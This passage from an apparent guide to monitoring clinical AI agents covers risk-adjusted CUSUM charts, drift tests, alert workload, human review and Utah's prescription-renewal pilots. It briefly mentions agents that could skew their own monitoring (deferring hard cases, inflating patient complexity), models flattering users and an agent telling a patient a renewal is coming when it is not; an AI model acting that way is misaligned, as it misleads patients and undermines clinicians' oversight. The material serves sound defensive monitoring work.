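A control chart is a simple way to judge whether a rate has changed by more than chance would explain. It plots the rate for each period between two limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the expected value. If the renewal agent handles 200 requests a week and should refer 28% of them, the standard deviation is about 3.2 percentage points and the limits are 18.5% and 37.5%. A week in which the agent refers 40% falls outside the limits and raises an alarm.

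The chart is slow to detect smaller changes because it uses only one week's data at a time. If the true rate rose from 28% to 33%, the weekly rate would cross the upper limit in only about one week in 13, so the alarm would take three months on average. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is faster because it adds up small deviations from case to case.

Neither chart, in its basic form, allows for case mix, so an influx of transplant patients could set off either one.

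### Adjusting for each patient's risk

Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, solved this problem for heart surgery by giving each patient a separate expected risk. The same method could monitor an agent. Suppose the clinic wants to know whether clinicians are rejecting more of its agent's drafts than they should. A statistical model, trained on earlier drafts, estimates the probability p that a clinician will reject the draft for this particular patient. After each decision, the chart updates a running total:

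C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + W(t))

The total, C, starts at zero, W is the score for the latest draft, and the clinic investigates when C exceeds a limit, h. C can't fall below zero, so a long run of good drafts can't offset a later decline.

The score compares two explanations. Either p is still right, or the odds of rejection, p/(1 − p), have doubled. Doubled odds correspond to a probability of 2p/(1 + p). W is the natural logarithm of how much more likely the clinician's decision is under the doubled odds than under p:

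W = ln(2/(1 + p)) if the clinician rejects the draft

W = −ln(1 + p) if the clinician signs it

Take a simple request with a 5% expected chance of rejection and a complicated one with a 40% chance.

| Expected chance of rejection | Chance if the odds double | Score if rejected | Score if signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | +0.644 | −0.049 |
| 40% | 57.1% | +0.357 | −0.336 |

Rejecting the simple draft adds more to the total because it is stronger evidence of a change. Doubling the odds of rejection makes a clinician 1.9 times as likely to reject the simple draft, but only 1.4 times as likely to reject the complicated one. A signature on the simple draft is weak evidence, since the clinician would probably have signed it either way. It therefore takes about 13 signed simple drafts to cancel one rejected simple draft, while one signed complicated draft nearly cancels a rejected complicated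 one.

Six drafts in a row might give this chart:

| Draft | Expected chance of rejection | Decision | W | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | Signed | −0.049 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | Rejected | +0.357 | 0.357 |
| 3 | 5% | Signed | −0.049 | 0.308 |
| 4 | 40% | Signed | −0.336 | 0 |
| 5 | 5% | Rejected | +0.644 | 0.644 |
| 6 | 40% | Rejected | +0.357 | 1.001 |

If the clinic takes on more complicated patients, clinicians will reject more drafts, but the total should keep returning to zero because the average score is negative for both simple and complicated requests, as long as the expected probabilities are right.

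Steiner and colleagues applied the method to 6,994 heart operations at one UK centre between 1992 and 1998. They used data from the first two years to estimate each patient's risk of dying within 30 days, which ranged from 2.5% to 86%. Only 2.5% of the trainee surgeons' patients died, compared with 6.6% overall, and an unadjusted chart signalled in March 1995 that the trainees were doing unusually well. The risk-adjusted chart showed that they were doing as well as expected, because they had been given lower-risk patients. For one experienced surgeon, the unadjusted chart signalled a rise in deaths just before the end of 1994, and this alarm also disappeared after adjustment.

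The trainees' figures had another bias that risk adjustment doesn't remove. When an operation ran into serious trouble, a senior surgeon took over and the case counted as the senior surgeon's. An agent that refers difficult requests to clinicians benefits in the same way if the clinic judges it only on the requests it finishes. The clinic should therefore also monitor referrals and judge whether they were needed.

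An alarm shows that something differs from expectation but doesn't identify the cause. Steiner and colleagues recommend that an independent clinician examine the cases that led to the alarm, since the risk model may lack an important fact. Their model omitted lung disease and technical difficulty, partly because surgeons could exaggerate such factors to make their results look better. An agent could unintentionally produce the same distortion. If the risk model uses the agent's notes, and the agent starts describing more patients as complicated, the expected rejection rate rises and the chart becomes less sensitive. The facts used for risk adjustment, like the rest of the patient context, should therefore come from the health record.

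The clinic may also want a chart that detects falling rejection rates, because a fall could mean that the drafts have improved or that clinicians have stopped reading them. Steiner and colleagues ran a chart to detect a halving of the odds alongside their chart for rising rates.

### Choosing the alarm limit

A higher h gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. With h at 4.5, the surgical chart would raise a false alarm about once every 9,600 patients, or once in nine years at that centre. If the odds of death doubled, the chart would detect this after 215 patients on average. A chart based on expected minus observed deaths, set to the same false alarm rate, would take 485. In later simulations reported in *Debate*, Woodall and Steiner also found that the risk-adjusted CUSUM performed much better than a popular display for tracking surgical results case by case.

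Raising h makes false alarms rarer much faster than it slows detection. By a standard approximation, lowering h from 4.5 to 3.5 on the surgical chart would make false alarms about three times as frequent but detect doubled odds only about 50 patients sooner.

The right limit also depends on how many cases the agent handles. If the clinic's agent drafted 1,000 renewals a week, for patients with a similar spread of risks, a limit of 4.5 would cause a false alarm about every ten weeks instead of every nine years. The clinic could then set a higher limit, because its agent would complete 215 drafts in little more than a working day. A small practice with 20 drafts a week would need nearly 11 weeks to collect the same evidence.

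### Tests that need few labelled cases

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal hypothesis tests, whose error rates are known in advance. It cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.

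The main proposal is to test separately for changed data and for worse performance. A test of inputs compares patient data from two periods and doesn't require anyone to judge whether the AI was right. For example, software can measure the gap between kidney test results from spring and autumn, then pool the results and split them randomly into two groups 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits produce a gap at least as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

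A changed input doesn't have to matter. The agent may handle older patients just as well as younger ones, and with enough data even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. The performance test therefore includes a tolerance, τ. If M₀ was the agent's performance at launch and M₁ is its performance now, the two hypotheses are:

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ (any decline is tolerable)

H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ (the decline is too large)

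This test needs labelled cases, in which somebody has established the right answer. Suppose clinicians agreed with 95% of 200 drafts at launch and 88% of 200 drafts now, and the clinic tolerates a fall of 3 points. The p-value is about 0.07, so the clinic can't reject H₀ at the usual 5% level, although agreement has fallen by 7 points. With the same percentages but 400 drafts in each period, the p-value would be about 0.02.

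Labelling cases takes clinicians' time, so Dolin and colleagues want tests that get more information from each label. One approach is to review the cases where the model is most uncertain, since errors tend to cluster there. A clinic that does this should not report the error rate in those cases as the agent's overall rate. Another approach is to substitute an earlier or more easily measured outcome, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90, but the link between the two outcomes can weaken over time. Testing correctness together with patient characteristics can also reveal errors that have shifted into one group of patients while the average error rate stays the same.

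Some changes do not show up in the inputs. If a new guideline lowers the safe dose of a drug, the right action changes for patients whose data look the same as last year's. Statisticians call this concept drift, and detecting it requires labels.

Dolin and colleagues' sequence of tests checks the data for changes first, and checks performance only if it finds one. That makes sense for a fixed predictive model, but a language-model agent can get worse after an update even when the patients and guidelines stay the same. Dolin and colleagues cover only predictive models, and acknowledge that their framework does not yet extend to language models or agents. A clinic that uses these tests on an agent should run the performance test after every known update and at regular intervals, whatever the data test shows.

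### When advice changes the outcome

Outcomes are a misleading measure of an AI's performance if people act on its advice. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) examines an algorithm that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians who trust it arrange early follow-up appointments for the patients it flags. If the appointments work, fewer of those patients return, and the algorithm's warnings look wrong.

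Suppose the algorithm flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would return without follow-up. Clinicians give appointments to 90% of the sicker half and 70% of the healthier half, and an appointment halves the risk. The average numbers would be:

| | Sicker half | Healthier half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Would return without follow-up | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Get an appointment | 45 | 35 | 80 |
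| Return despite an appointment | 13.5 | 3.5 | 17 |
| Return after no appointment | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Only 23 of the 100 patients return, so the share of correct warnings seems to have fallen from 40% to 23%. Counting only the 20 patients without an appointment also gives too low a figure, because they are healthier than the rest and only 6 of them (30%) return. The bias grows as clinicians follow the advice more often, so a monitor could report a steady decline in performance even though the algorithm hasn't changed.

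Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this. It weights each patient without an appointment by 1 divided by their probability of not getting an appointment. In the sicker half that probability is 10%, so the three who returned count as 30 (3 ÷ 0.1). In the healthier half it is 30%, so the three who returned count as 10 (3 ÷ 0.3). The total is 40, which is the correct number.

The hospital knows the probabilities exactly if it assigns appointments at random, even if it gives a higher chance to the patients who seem to need an appointment most. Without randomisation, it has to estimate the probabilities by first observing what clinicians do. The estimates are reliable only if the records contain everything that influenced both the clinicians' decisions and the outcomes, and if every kind of patient had some chance of each treatment. The last condition tends to fail when the algorithm is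 good, because clinicians then follow it nearly every time.

Feng and colleagues compared six corrected monitoring methods and an uncorrected one in simulations with twelve kinds of decline. The uncorrected monitor was the fastest when the decline affected everyone, but one of the slowest in some other situations. The best corrected method checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme for any group of patients, given the treatment they received. This method needs no weights and worked about as well without randomisation, but its results are harder to interpret than a simple accuracy figure. Randomisation helped the simpler methods only in some cases, mainly when the decline affected patients who got the less common treatment.

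The same feedback affects the renewal agent. If it refers a woman with failing kidneys and a clinician stops her metformin, she stays well, and outcome data alone would make the referral look unnecessary. Randomly renewing the drug for patients like her would be unethical. The random sample of requests avoids the problem because clinicians decide those requests without seeing the agent's drafts.

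### Drift measured in 2025 and 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, is a clear example of drift in a working agent. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, the company lowered the agent's default reasoning effort on 4 March 2026 and released a faulty change to how the agent stores data on 26 March. On 16 April it added an instruction to write less, which made the agent's code worse. It had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April.

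Anthropic reports that each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation, and the company's tests did not reproduce the problems at first. InfoQ (2026) reports that the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% fall in quality. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in an agent's success rate from 80% to 77%, a test needs about 2,300 separate cases per version.

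In an independent audit of traces from the same period, Stella Laurenzo analysed 234,760 tool calls from 6,852 sessions and found that the agent had moved from researching first to editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in the audit, but the symptoms described in the two closely match. A clinic could use its own traces to count, for example, how often the agent opens the medication list and kidney result before it drafts.

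An agent's tool use can also change when the agent hasn't. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) tested 20 models in 18 simulated environments that changed partway through. The average number of tool rounds per task rose from 10.7 before a change to 12.7 on the first affected task, then fell to 11.2 by the fourth. A short peak like this may mean that a tool or record system has changed and the agent is adapting. A new model can produce a much larger and lasting difference. GPT-5.4 consulted earlier records 0.14 times per task and GPT-5.5 consulted them 6.41 times, although both made similar numbers of calls to the current environment. A clinic that switched between them would need a new baseline for record access.

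A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of ChatGPT-5 run through the same programming interface about two months apart. In August, the model showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour, such as flattering users, as positive behaviour, such as challenging them. In October, it showed roughly ten times as much positive behaviour as negative. ChatGPT-4o gave similar results both times, so a difference in the testing method is a less likely explanation.

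A model's behaviour may change even when its version number does not. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o to evaluate agents that adapt themselves. The measured influence averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May but was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers conclude that OpenAI must have updated the model without announcing it. Eight results of exactly zero could also come from a fault in the test, such as software that could no longer read the model's answers, though the researchers did check that the protocol and version were the same.

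Measured drift is evidence of a change in the agent only if it exceeds the variation between runs of an unchanged model. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that in some tests every repeated answer was different at a randomness setting of 0.7. Wording matters less than decisions, so *RADE* (2026) proposes counting the share of test requests whose type of outcome changes between versions, for example from renewal to referral. This can reveal changes that cancel out in the overall rate. If ten cases in 100 move from referral to renewal and ten move the other way, the referral rate stays the same but the measure is 20%. If two runs of the same version differ on 5% of cases, though, a result of 6% after an update is weak evidence that the agent has changed.

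*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) made this comparison of a model with itself a standard step. After confirming that two samples of an unchanged model showed no difference, Kaplan trained two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, to create drift of known strength. The method could detect shifts of a few percentage points. In a preliminary run, an overall score across seven types of behaviour did not change, because the drift was concentrated in particular types.

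Reasoning before answering hid the drift in one of the models. Its answers stayed normal even when three-quarters of its training examples were harmful, but with reasoning switched off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Reasoning effort is one of the settings that Anthropic changed in Claude Code. A clinic should record this setting with the model version and repeat its tests whenever the setting changes.

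Some published figures for agent drift come from simulations rather than measurements of real agents. *Agent Drift* (2026), for example, reports detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions, but this figure depends on the assumptions built into the simulation.

None of these measurements comes from an agent at work in care. The nearest attempt is a test for chatbots that talk to patients, described in *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* (Harada, 2026). The test asks a model which of two things is harder, where the things include materials such as steel and ideas such as death and kindness. ChatGPT gave the same answer to all 64 repeated pairs, so a later change should stand out. But the study took place in one session and did not measure drift over time, and stable answers to these questions are weak evidence about whether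 an agent will renew the right drug.

Older evidence suggests that a model's medical answers can change. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, points out that research on mental health care treats "GPT-4" as one model, although its behaviour differed between versions. Between March and June 2023, its accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%, and its results on US medical licensing questions also changed. These results come from test questions, so they don't show how often a deployed agent's decisions would change.

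### Small groups, late outcomes and old models

Risk adjustment lets a clinic put patients with different risks on one chart, but a problem that affects only a small group will still take a long time to show up. If the agent sees ten patients with a rare disease each month, collecting 215 cases takes nearly two years.

Outcome data may also arrive too late. A chart of hospital admissions within 30 days of a renewal is always at least 30 days behind, and an agent that handles 200 renewals a day would complete 6,000 more in that time. Counts of rejected drafts are available within hours, but they are useful only if clinicians read the drafts properly. A clinic could chart both, using rejections to spot changes quickly and admissions to check that rejections still reflect real problems.

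A clinic that monitors small groups separately soon has many charts. If it runs 50 independent tests at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. If it required much stronger evidence from every test, it would get fewer false alarms but miss real changes. Kaplan's results show why a single overall score would not solve the problem. Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The clinic might, for example, accept that one alarm in ten will be false on average.

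The risk model behind a chart can be wrong from the start. Steiner and colleagues tested this by repeatedly resampling the 2,218 operations they used to estimate patients' risks. In some resamples, the experienced surgeon's chart briefly crossed the alarm limit. A clinic with a few hundred past drafts would have much less certain estimates.

Risk models can also become outdated. If a new drug or guideline changes how often clinicians should reject a draft, the chart will raise alarms about an agent that is behaving well. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that after a real change, a monitor's old calibration may have to be suspended and rebuilt. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) argues that fixed baselines are useless for groups of agents, which naturally drift as they interact, and that the chart therefore has to adapt.

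Updating the risk model can hide a small, gradual decline by making it part of the baseline, a problem Steiner and colleagues had already identified in surgery. A clinic can keep two charts, one using the original risk model and one using an updated model. If only the original chart raises an alarm, either good practice has changed or the agent has slowly got worse. The clinic can find out which by comparing the agent's decisions with clinicians' independent decisions on a random sample of requests.

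## Alerts, human review and the duty to act

An alert helps a patient only if somebody reads it in time and can act on it. Because real problems are rare, even a good monitor sends its reviewers mostly acceptable runs.

### The workload from rare problems

Suppose a hospital's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, of which 10 are real problems. Its monitor has a sensitivity of 95% and a false alarm rate of 4%, about as good as TraceAegis achieved with its best model on simulated clinic runs. On an average day, it flags:

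- 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 real problems
- 0.04 × 9,990 ≈ 400 acceptable runs

That makes about 409 alerts a day, of which 2.3% are real. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes about 20 hours. One person working eight hours could review 160, so the backlog would grow by about 250 a day. If the hospital holds every flagged draft until somebody reviews it, nearly all the patients who wait will be waiting for a draft that was fine.

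The monitor is still useful. Only about one in 19,000 unflagged runs is a problem, so a flagged run is over 400 times as likely to be one. Whether it deserves a review depends on the harm that the review could prevent. Let p be the probability that the run is a problem, c the cost of a review and L the harm that a review would prevent if the run is a problem, with c and L in the same units. A review is worthwhile when

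p > c / L.

When 2.3% of alerts identify a real problem, reviewing the average alert makes sense if preventing one problem is worth more than 43 reviews, or a little over two hours of work. Preventing a wrong dose of a blood thinner is easily worth that much time, but preventing a duplicate appointment reminder probably isn't. This calculation assumes that the reviewer will recognise the problem in time to stop it.

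The hospital could reduce the workload with a second check. Suppose another monitor examines the 409 alerts and keeps 90% of the real problems but only 10% of the false alarms.

It could also set thresholds by clinical risk. Suppose 1,000 of the day's runs are high-risk, such as prescription renewals, and contain six of the ten problems. The other 9,000 are low-risk, such as bookings, and contain four. A lower threshold for the high-risk runs might give a sensitivity of 98% and a false alarm rate of 10%, while a higher threshold for the low-risk runs might give a sensitivity of 60% and a false alarm rate of 0.5%.

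| Arrangement | Alerts a day | Real problems flagged | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, one threshold | 409 | 9.5 of 10 | 2.3% | 20 hours |
| With a second check | 49 | 8.6 of 10 | 18% | 2.4 hours |
| Thresholds by risk | 153 | 8.3 of 10 | 5.4% | 7.6 hours |

In this invented example, the second monitor saves 18 hours of work a day but misses about 350 more problems a year. It can't catch problems that the first monitor missed. The saving depends on the two monitors making different mistakes. If they use the same language model or read the same incomplete record, the second monitor might confirm half of the false alarms, and the reviewers would still have more than ten hours of work.

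Setting thresholds by risk protects high-risk patients better, because the monitor misses only 0.12 of their problems a day instead of 0.3. But it misses 1.6 of the four low-risk problems. Some of those may not be minor, because a cancelled appointment matters much more to a patient waiting for a cancer scan than to one due for a routine eye test. The hospital should set the risk level by the patient's circumstances as well as the type of task.

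### Alert fatigue and automation bias

These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every real problem they see, but people who get many false alarms respond less to real ones, an effect known as alert fatigue. Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, describe this effect in software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some of these tools had too little testing outside the hospitals that developed them, and they caused so much alert fatigue that clinicians responded less to patients who really were getting worse.

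A tool that alerts often can still miss most cases. The Epic Sepsis Model, which is widely used, missed 67% of patients with sepsis in an external study, according to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026).

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough scrutiny. When someone reviews an agent's drafts, this bias adds to alert fatigue, because dismissing the alert and trusting the agent both end with the reviewer signing the draft. A reviewer who dismissed all 409 alerts unread would still be right 97.7% of the time.

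Baydili and colleagues argue that having a human in the loop is not enough if clinicians can't reliably detect errors, lack time to question outputs or receive too many recommendations. Careful checking takes time. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente in California, told HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026) that he and his colleagues end up correcting their AI software's notes because it misses emotional tone. Safety researchers quoted in the same article worry that other clinicians will not be as diligent.

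A clinic can measure its reviewers' attention by planting drafts with known errors in the queue, as long as the software blocks these drafts from reaching a pharmacy. If reviewers catch 16 of 20, their detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 94%. If a monitor flags 95% of problems and reviewers catch 80% of those, the clinic would stop about 76% of all problems.

### Five responses to an alert

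A hospital can respond to an alert in several ways, from keeping a record to stopping the agent:

| Response | When the clinic might use it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Log the deviation | The agent opens a discharge summary for the first time | Does nothing for the patient if the run was wrong |
| Sample runs for review | Referrals rise slightly for similar patients | May take weeks to find a fault |
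| Require approval | Clinicians reject more drafts after a model update | Takes staff time and delays patients |
| Restrict tools | The agent opens records that no request explains | Staff must do part of the agent's work |
| Pause the agent | A draft for the wrong patient reaches a pharmacy | Staff must do all of it |

Baydili and colleagues recommend matching oversight to clinical risk. Administrative tasks may need only an audit afterwards, while treatment decisions and actions the software takes itself need checks beforehand and a clear way to escalate.

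An agent's risk can be hard to judge. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes four risk tiers, with health care in the highest and drafts that a person reviews in the lowest. The clinic's renewal agent fits both descriptions. The lowest tier is clearly wrong if clinicians sign the agent's drafts within seconds.

Requiring approval may add nothing if a clinician already has to sign an agent's drafts. A clinic would have to change the review instead, for example by asking a second clinician to check drafts for patients with recent hospital stays.

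Restricting an agent's tools can preserve some of its usefulness. If the renewal agent starts writing bad drafts, the clinic can remove its drafting tool but let it keep gathering medication lists and kidney results for clinicians. The clinic should test the restricted version first, because an agent that can no longer draft a renewal may still tell a patient that the renewal is on its way.

Some responses need to be automatic, because a reviewer may not see an alert for hours. But if every alert paused the agent, the hospital's monitor would cause about 400 needless pauses a day. Automatic stops are better suited to exact checks, such as whether patient numbers match, and they should usually stop only the run that triggered the alert.

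Utah's pilot with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, uses stops of this kind. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the system must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidality, severe side effects, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person. The system can still miss signs of mania, because the rule applies only when the software recognises them.

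Pausing the whole agent should normally require a confirmed serious event or strong evidence of a fault across many runs. Someone also needs the authority to pause it at night and at weekends.

### Pausing an agent without stopping care

A pause can harm patients too. The woman in the first metformin example last received her drug 84 days ago. If that was a 90-day supply and she took it as prescribed, she has six days of tablets left, and a week's pause would leave her without any. A pause also adds to clinicians' work. If the agent handles 200 requests a day and a clinician needs four minutes to handle each one instead, the clinic must find more than 13 extra hours of clinicians' time a day.

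One fallback is to let the agent continue but have a clinician review everything. Utah requires this after a serious incident in its newer pilots, in which AI treats acne or plans pelvic floor therapy. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, if there is a critical failure, data breach or severe adverse event, the system must immediately stop working autonomously and physicians must go back to reviewing every case. The company must also report the event within 24 hours.

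This lets care continue as long as there are enough physicians, but it is unsafe if the fault hides information from them. If the agent has lost access to discharge summaries, for example, a physician who reads only its drafts will not learn that a hospital stopped the patient's metformin.

The clinic therefore needs a fallback that works without the agent. Staff should have a list of open requests that they can sort by how soon each patient will run out of the drug and how dangerous stopping it suddenly would be. They also need enough recent practice to process renewals themselves, and they may not have it after a year of relying on the agent. If the fault arrived with an update, returning to the previous version may be faster, provided that version still works with the clinic's current systems.

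Stopping an agent halfway through a run can create a new problem by leaving a task unfinished. For example, a booking agent might have cancelled a patient's old appointment but not yet made the new one. The trace shows which runs stopped in this state, so staff can finish them.

Pausing the agent also does nothing about prescriptions it has already helped to issue. If the fault began with an update on 1 March and the clinic discovers it on 10 March, somebody has to check the runs from those ten days and call any patients at risk. The clinic should rerun its reference cases before restarting the agent, and require full review for a while afterwards.

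### Utah's staged release

Doctronic's prescription renewal pilot in Utah shows how a regulator can reduce human review in stages. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter to the state's medical licensing board, describes three phases:

| Phase | Human review |
|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | A clinician reviews the renewal soon after the system issues it |
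| 3 | Clinicians review random samples |

Fierce Healthcare reported that the company would check 10% of cases in phase 2, but Healthesystems describes contract terms under which physicians would review every decision after it was made, for the next 1,000 patients. The state's letter fits the Healthesystems account better. If only 10% of cases were checked, nine in ten errors would go unreviewed.

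The state has also changed the rule for leaving phase 1. According to the Utah office's Q&A, the pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of little more than one for each of the roughly 190 drugs. Now each group of medications advances only after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. The state also removed butalbital (a sedative used for headaches) and flecainide (a treatment for abnormal heart rhythms) from the list.

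Reviewing 250 prescriptions can't rule out a rare danger. If one renewal in 1,000 is seriously wrong, there is a 78% chance that a set of 250 contains none. The error rate would have to be about 1.2% for the set to have a 95% chance of containing at least one. This is a good reason to keep reviewing every renewal in phase 2, when the drug may already be on its way to the patient but a physician can still call.

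In the pilot's first five months, the first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the proposed renewals. Counting second opinions on the rest raised agreement to 97%, Fierce Healthcare reports. Only disputed cases got a second opinion, so second opinions could only raise the agreement rate.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* presentation to the medical board offers a fairer comparison, stating that reviewers agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. But the reviewers relied on information that the AI had gathered. If the system failed to obtain a discharge summary or ask about a side effect, the reviewing physician might have approved the same mistake. Agreement shows that the system draws reasonable conclusions from the information it has, but gives little evidence that the information is complete. The state has started an independent evaluation, which could test this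 by giving reviewers the full health record.

When it called for the pilot's immediate suspension, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that patients who keep renewing drugs without an assessment may stay on outdated or suboptimal treatment for months or years. Each renewal might look acceptable by itself, so an agreement rate would not reveal this harm.

The state refused to suspend the pilot because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. It pointed out that patients must see a physician regularly, in person or by telehealth, and that the system asks about side effects and whether the drug is still working. This is a strong defence of phase 1, but it doesn't settle whether phases 2 and 3 will be safe.

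The dispute was also about who should have a say. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads the board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that members learned of the pilot from the news. The state replied in its letter that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group. HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews in the Nolla Health acne pilot.

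The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to report each month how many requests its system accepts and denies, and how often physicians agree with each kind of decision. Doctronic must also report complaints, and any adverse outcome of a renewal that it becomes aware of. It may not learn of some adverse outcomes, because a patient who has a bad reaction may go to an emergency department that has never heard of Doctronic. A report of no serious incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it first appears.

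Utah's rules require companies to treat handing a case to a person as correct behaviour, and the state writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by handing over fewer cases. This is useful because a company might otherwise raise its renewal rate by making its system less cautious.

The office can end the agreement at any time. The pilot's first term ran until October 2026, and the company needs the office's approval to continue after that.

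### Responsible for work they no longer do

Every prescription in Utah's pilots carries a licensed physician's name, whether or not that physician has read it. In the last phase of the acne pilot, most prescriptions could go out without the named physician seeing them.

Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 physicians and nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026 for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*. One of the study's five themes was "delegating action without delegating responsibility". Another was that automation redistributes work instead of removing it. Participants expected less routine administration and better coordination, but more work checking the AI and handling exceptions.

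These are mostly expectations, since few clinicians have worked with such agents. The participants also volunteered, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. Still, their concern is consistent with the arithmetic, because a monitor creates hours of new work even when problems are rare. If a hospital gives this work to clinicians without reducing their other duties, hurried approvals become more likely.

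Naming a physician gives pharmacists someone to call with questions and gives patients who suffer harm someone to hold to account. Utah also places some of the burden on companies. They must carry insurance for their AI's errors or cover the cost themselves, and they may not broadly disclaim liability.

Naming a responsible physician gives patients little protection if the physician can't influence what the system does. Cognizant argues that holding clinicians accountable for a defect deep inside an AI system is difficult unless they can see the system's confidence level. A hospital that makes a clinician responsible for an agent should also give that person time to review its work, access to its traces and the power to pause it.

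### How common continuing oversight is

Many health organisations test AI before using it, but there is much less evidence that they keep monitoring it. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* describes interviews with 27 US health care leaders in May and June 2026. Of the organisations that used AI from outside suppliers, 92% had evaluated it. Only 12 of the 27 leaders (44%) had a dedicated testing environment.

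Some used "validation" to mean checking that a workflow functioned, while others meant tracking accuracy, bias and drift over time. The 92% figure therefore doesn't measure how many organisations would notice if an agent got worse after launch.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reviewed 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none of the studies described a formal way for clinicians to oversee the system after launch.

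None of the 12 studies of live software reported continuing human oversight, but this is too little evidence for Yesil's conclusion that oversight vanishes when the software goes live. A hospital may monitor a system without describing this in a paper, especially if the study ended soon after launch. The sample is also small. Even if one in five such studies reported continuing oversight, a sample of 12 would contain no such reports about 7% of the time. The result does suggest that hospitals have few published examples to copy.

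### Legal duties in the United States

No single US law requires a hospital to monitor all its AI agents. Conteh and colleagues describe a system in which several federal bodies each cover part of the problem and states add their own rules.

The Security Rule of HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires hospitals and the vendors that handle their patient data to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information. HIPAA's breach rules require them to notify patients and the government when protected data is exposed. These duties apply to an agent's access to records, but not to the quality of its decisions. If the renewal agent opens the right patient's record and then drafts a renewal for the wrong drug, there may be no HIPAA violation.

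The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and hospitals have reporting duties too. Conteh and colleagues nevertheless identify monitoring after release as one of the main gaps in US regulation. According to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*, the FDA has published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and invited comments until 19 October 2026. The paper includes possible approaches to monitoring after release but does not create any duties.

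Many care agents fall outside medical device rules. US law excludes software for administrative support, such as scheduling and billing, and some decision support for clinicians, if they can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The Epic Sepsis Model was used as decision support without FDA clearance, so only hospitals' own governance applied to it, according to Cognizant. Raj Ratwani, a safety researcher at MedStar Health, told HealthDay that no federal safeguard exists for vetting software that writes clinical notes.

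Prescription renewal is less clear. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, reported that in January 2026 the FDA declined to comment on the Doctronic pilot, saying it fell outside its regulatory purview. In July, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA had signalled it didn't plan to intervene. Utah can waive only its own rules, and its agreement with Doctronic states that federal law still applies. The FDA could therefore change its position later.

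If an agent falls outside the device rules, most of the detailed duties to monitor and report have to come from state agreements, vendor contracts or the hospital's own policy. Utah's agreement with Doctronic is unusually specific, and a clinic in another state could use the agreement's monthly figures as a model for its own contract.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act will impose more direct duties on hospitals that use high-risk AI. Under Article 26, as Cognizant summarises it, they must:

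- follow the supplier's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- monitor the system in use
- keep its automatic logs for at least six months
- inform the supplier and the authorities immediately of a serious incident

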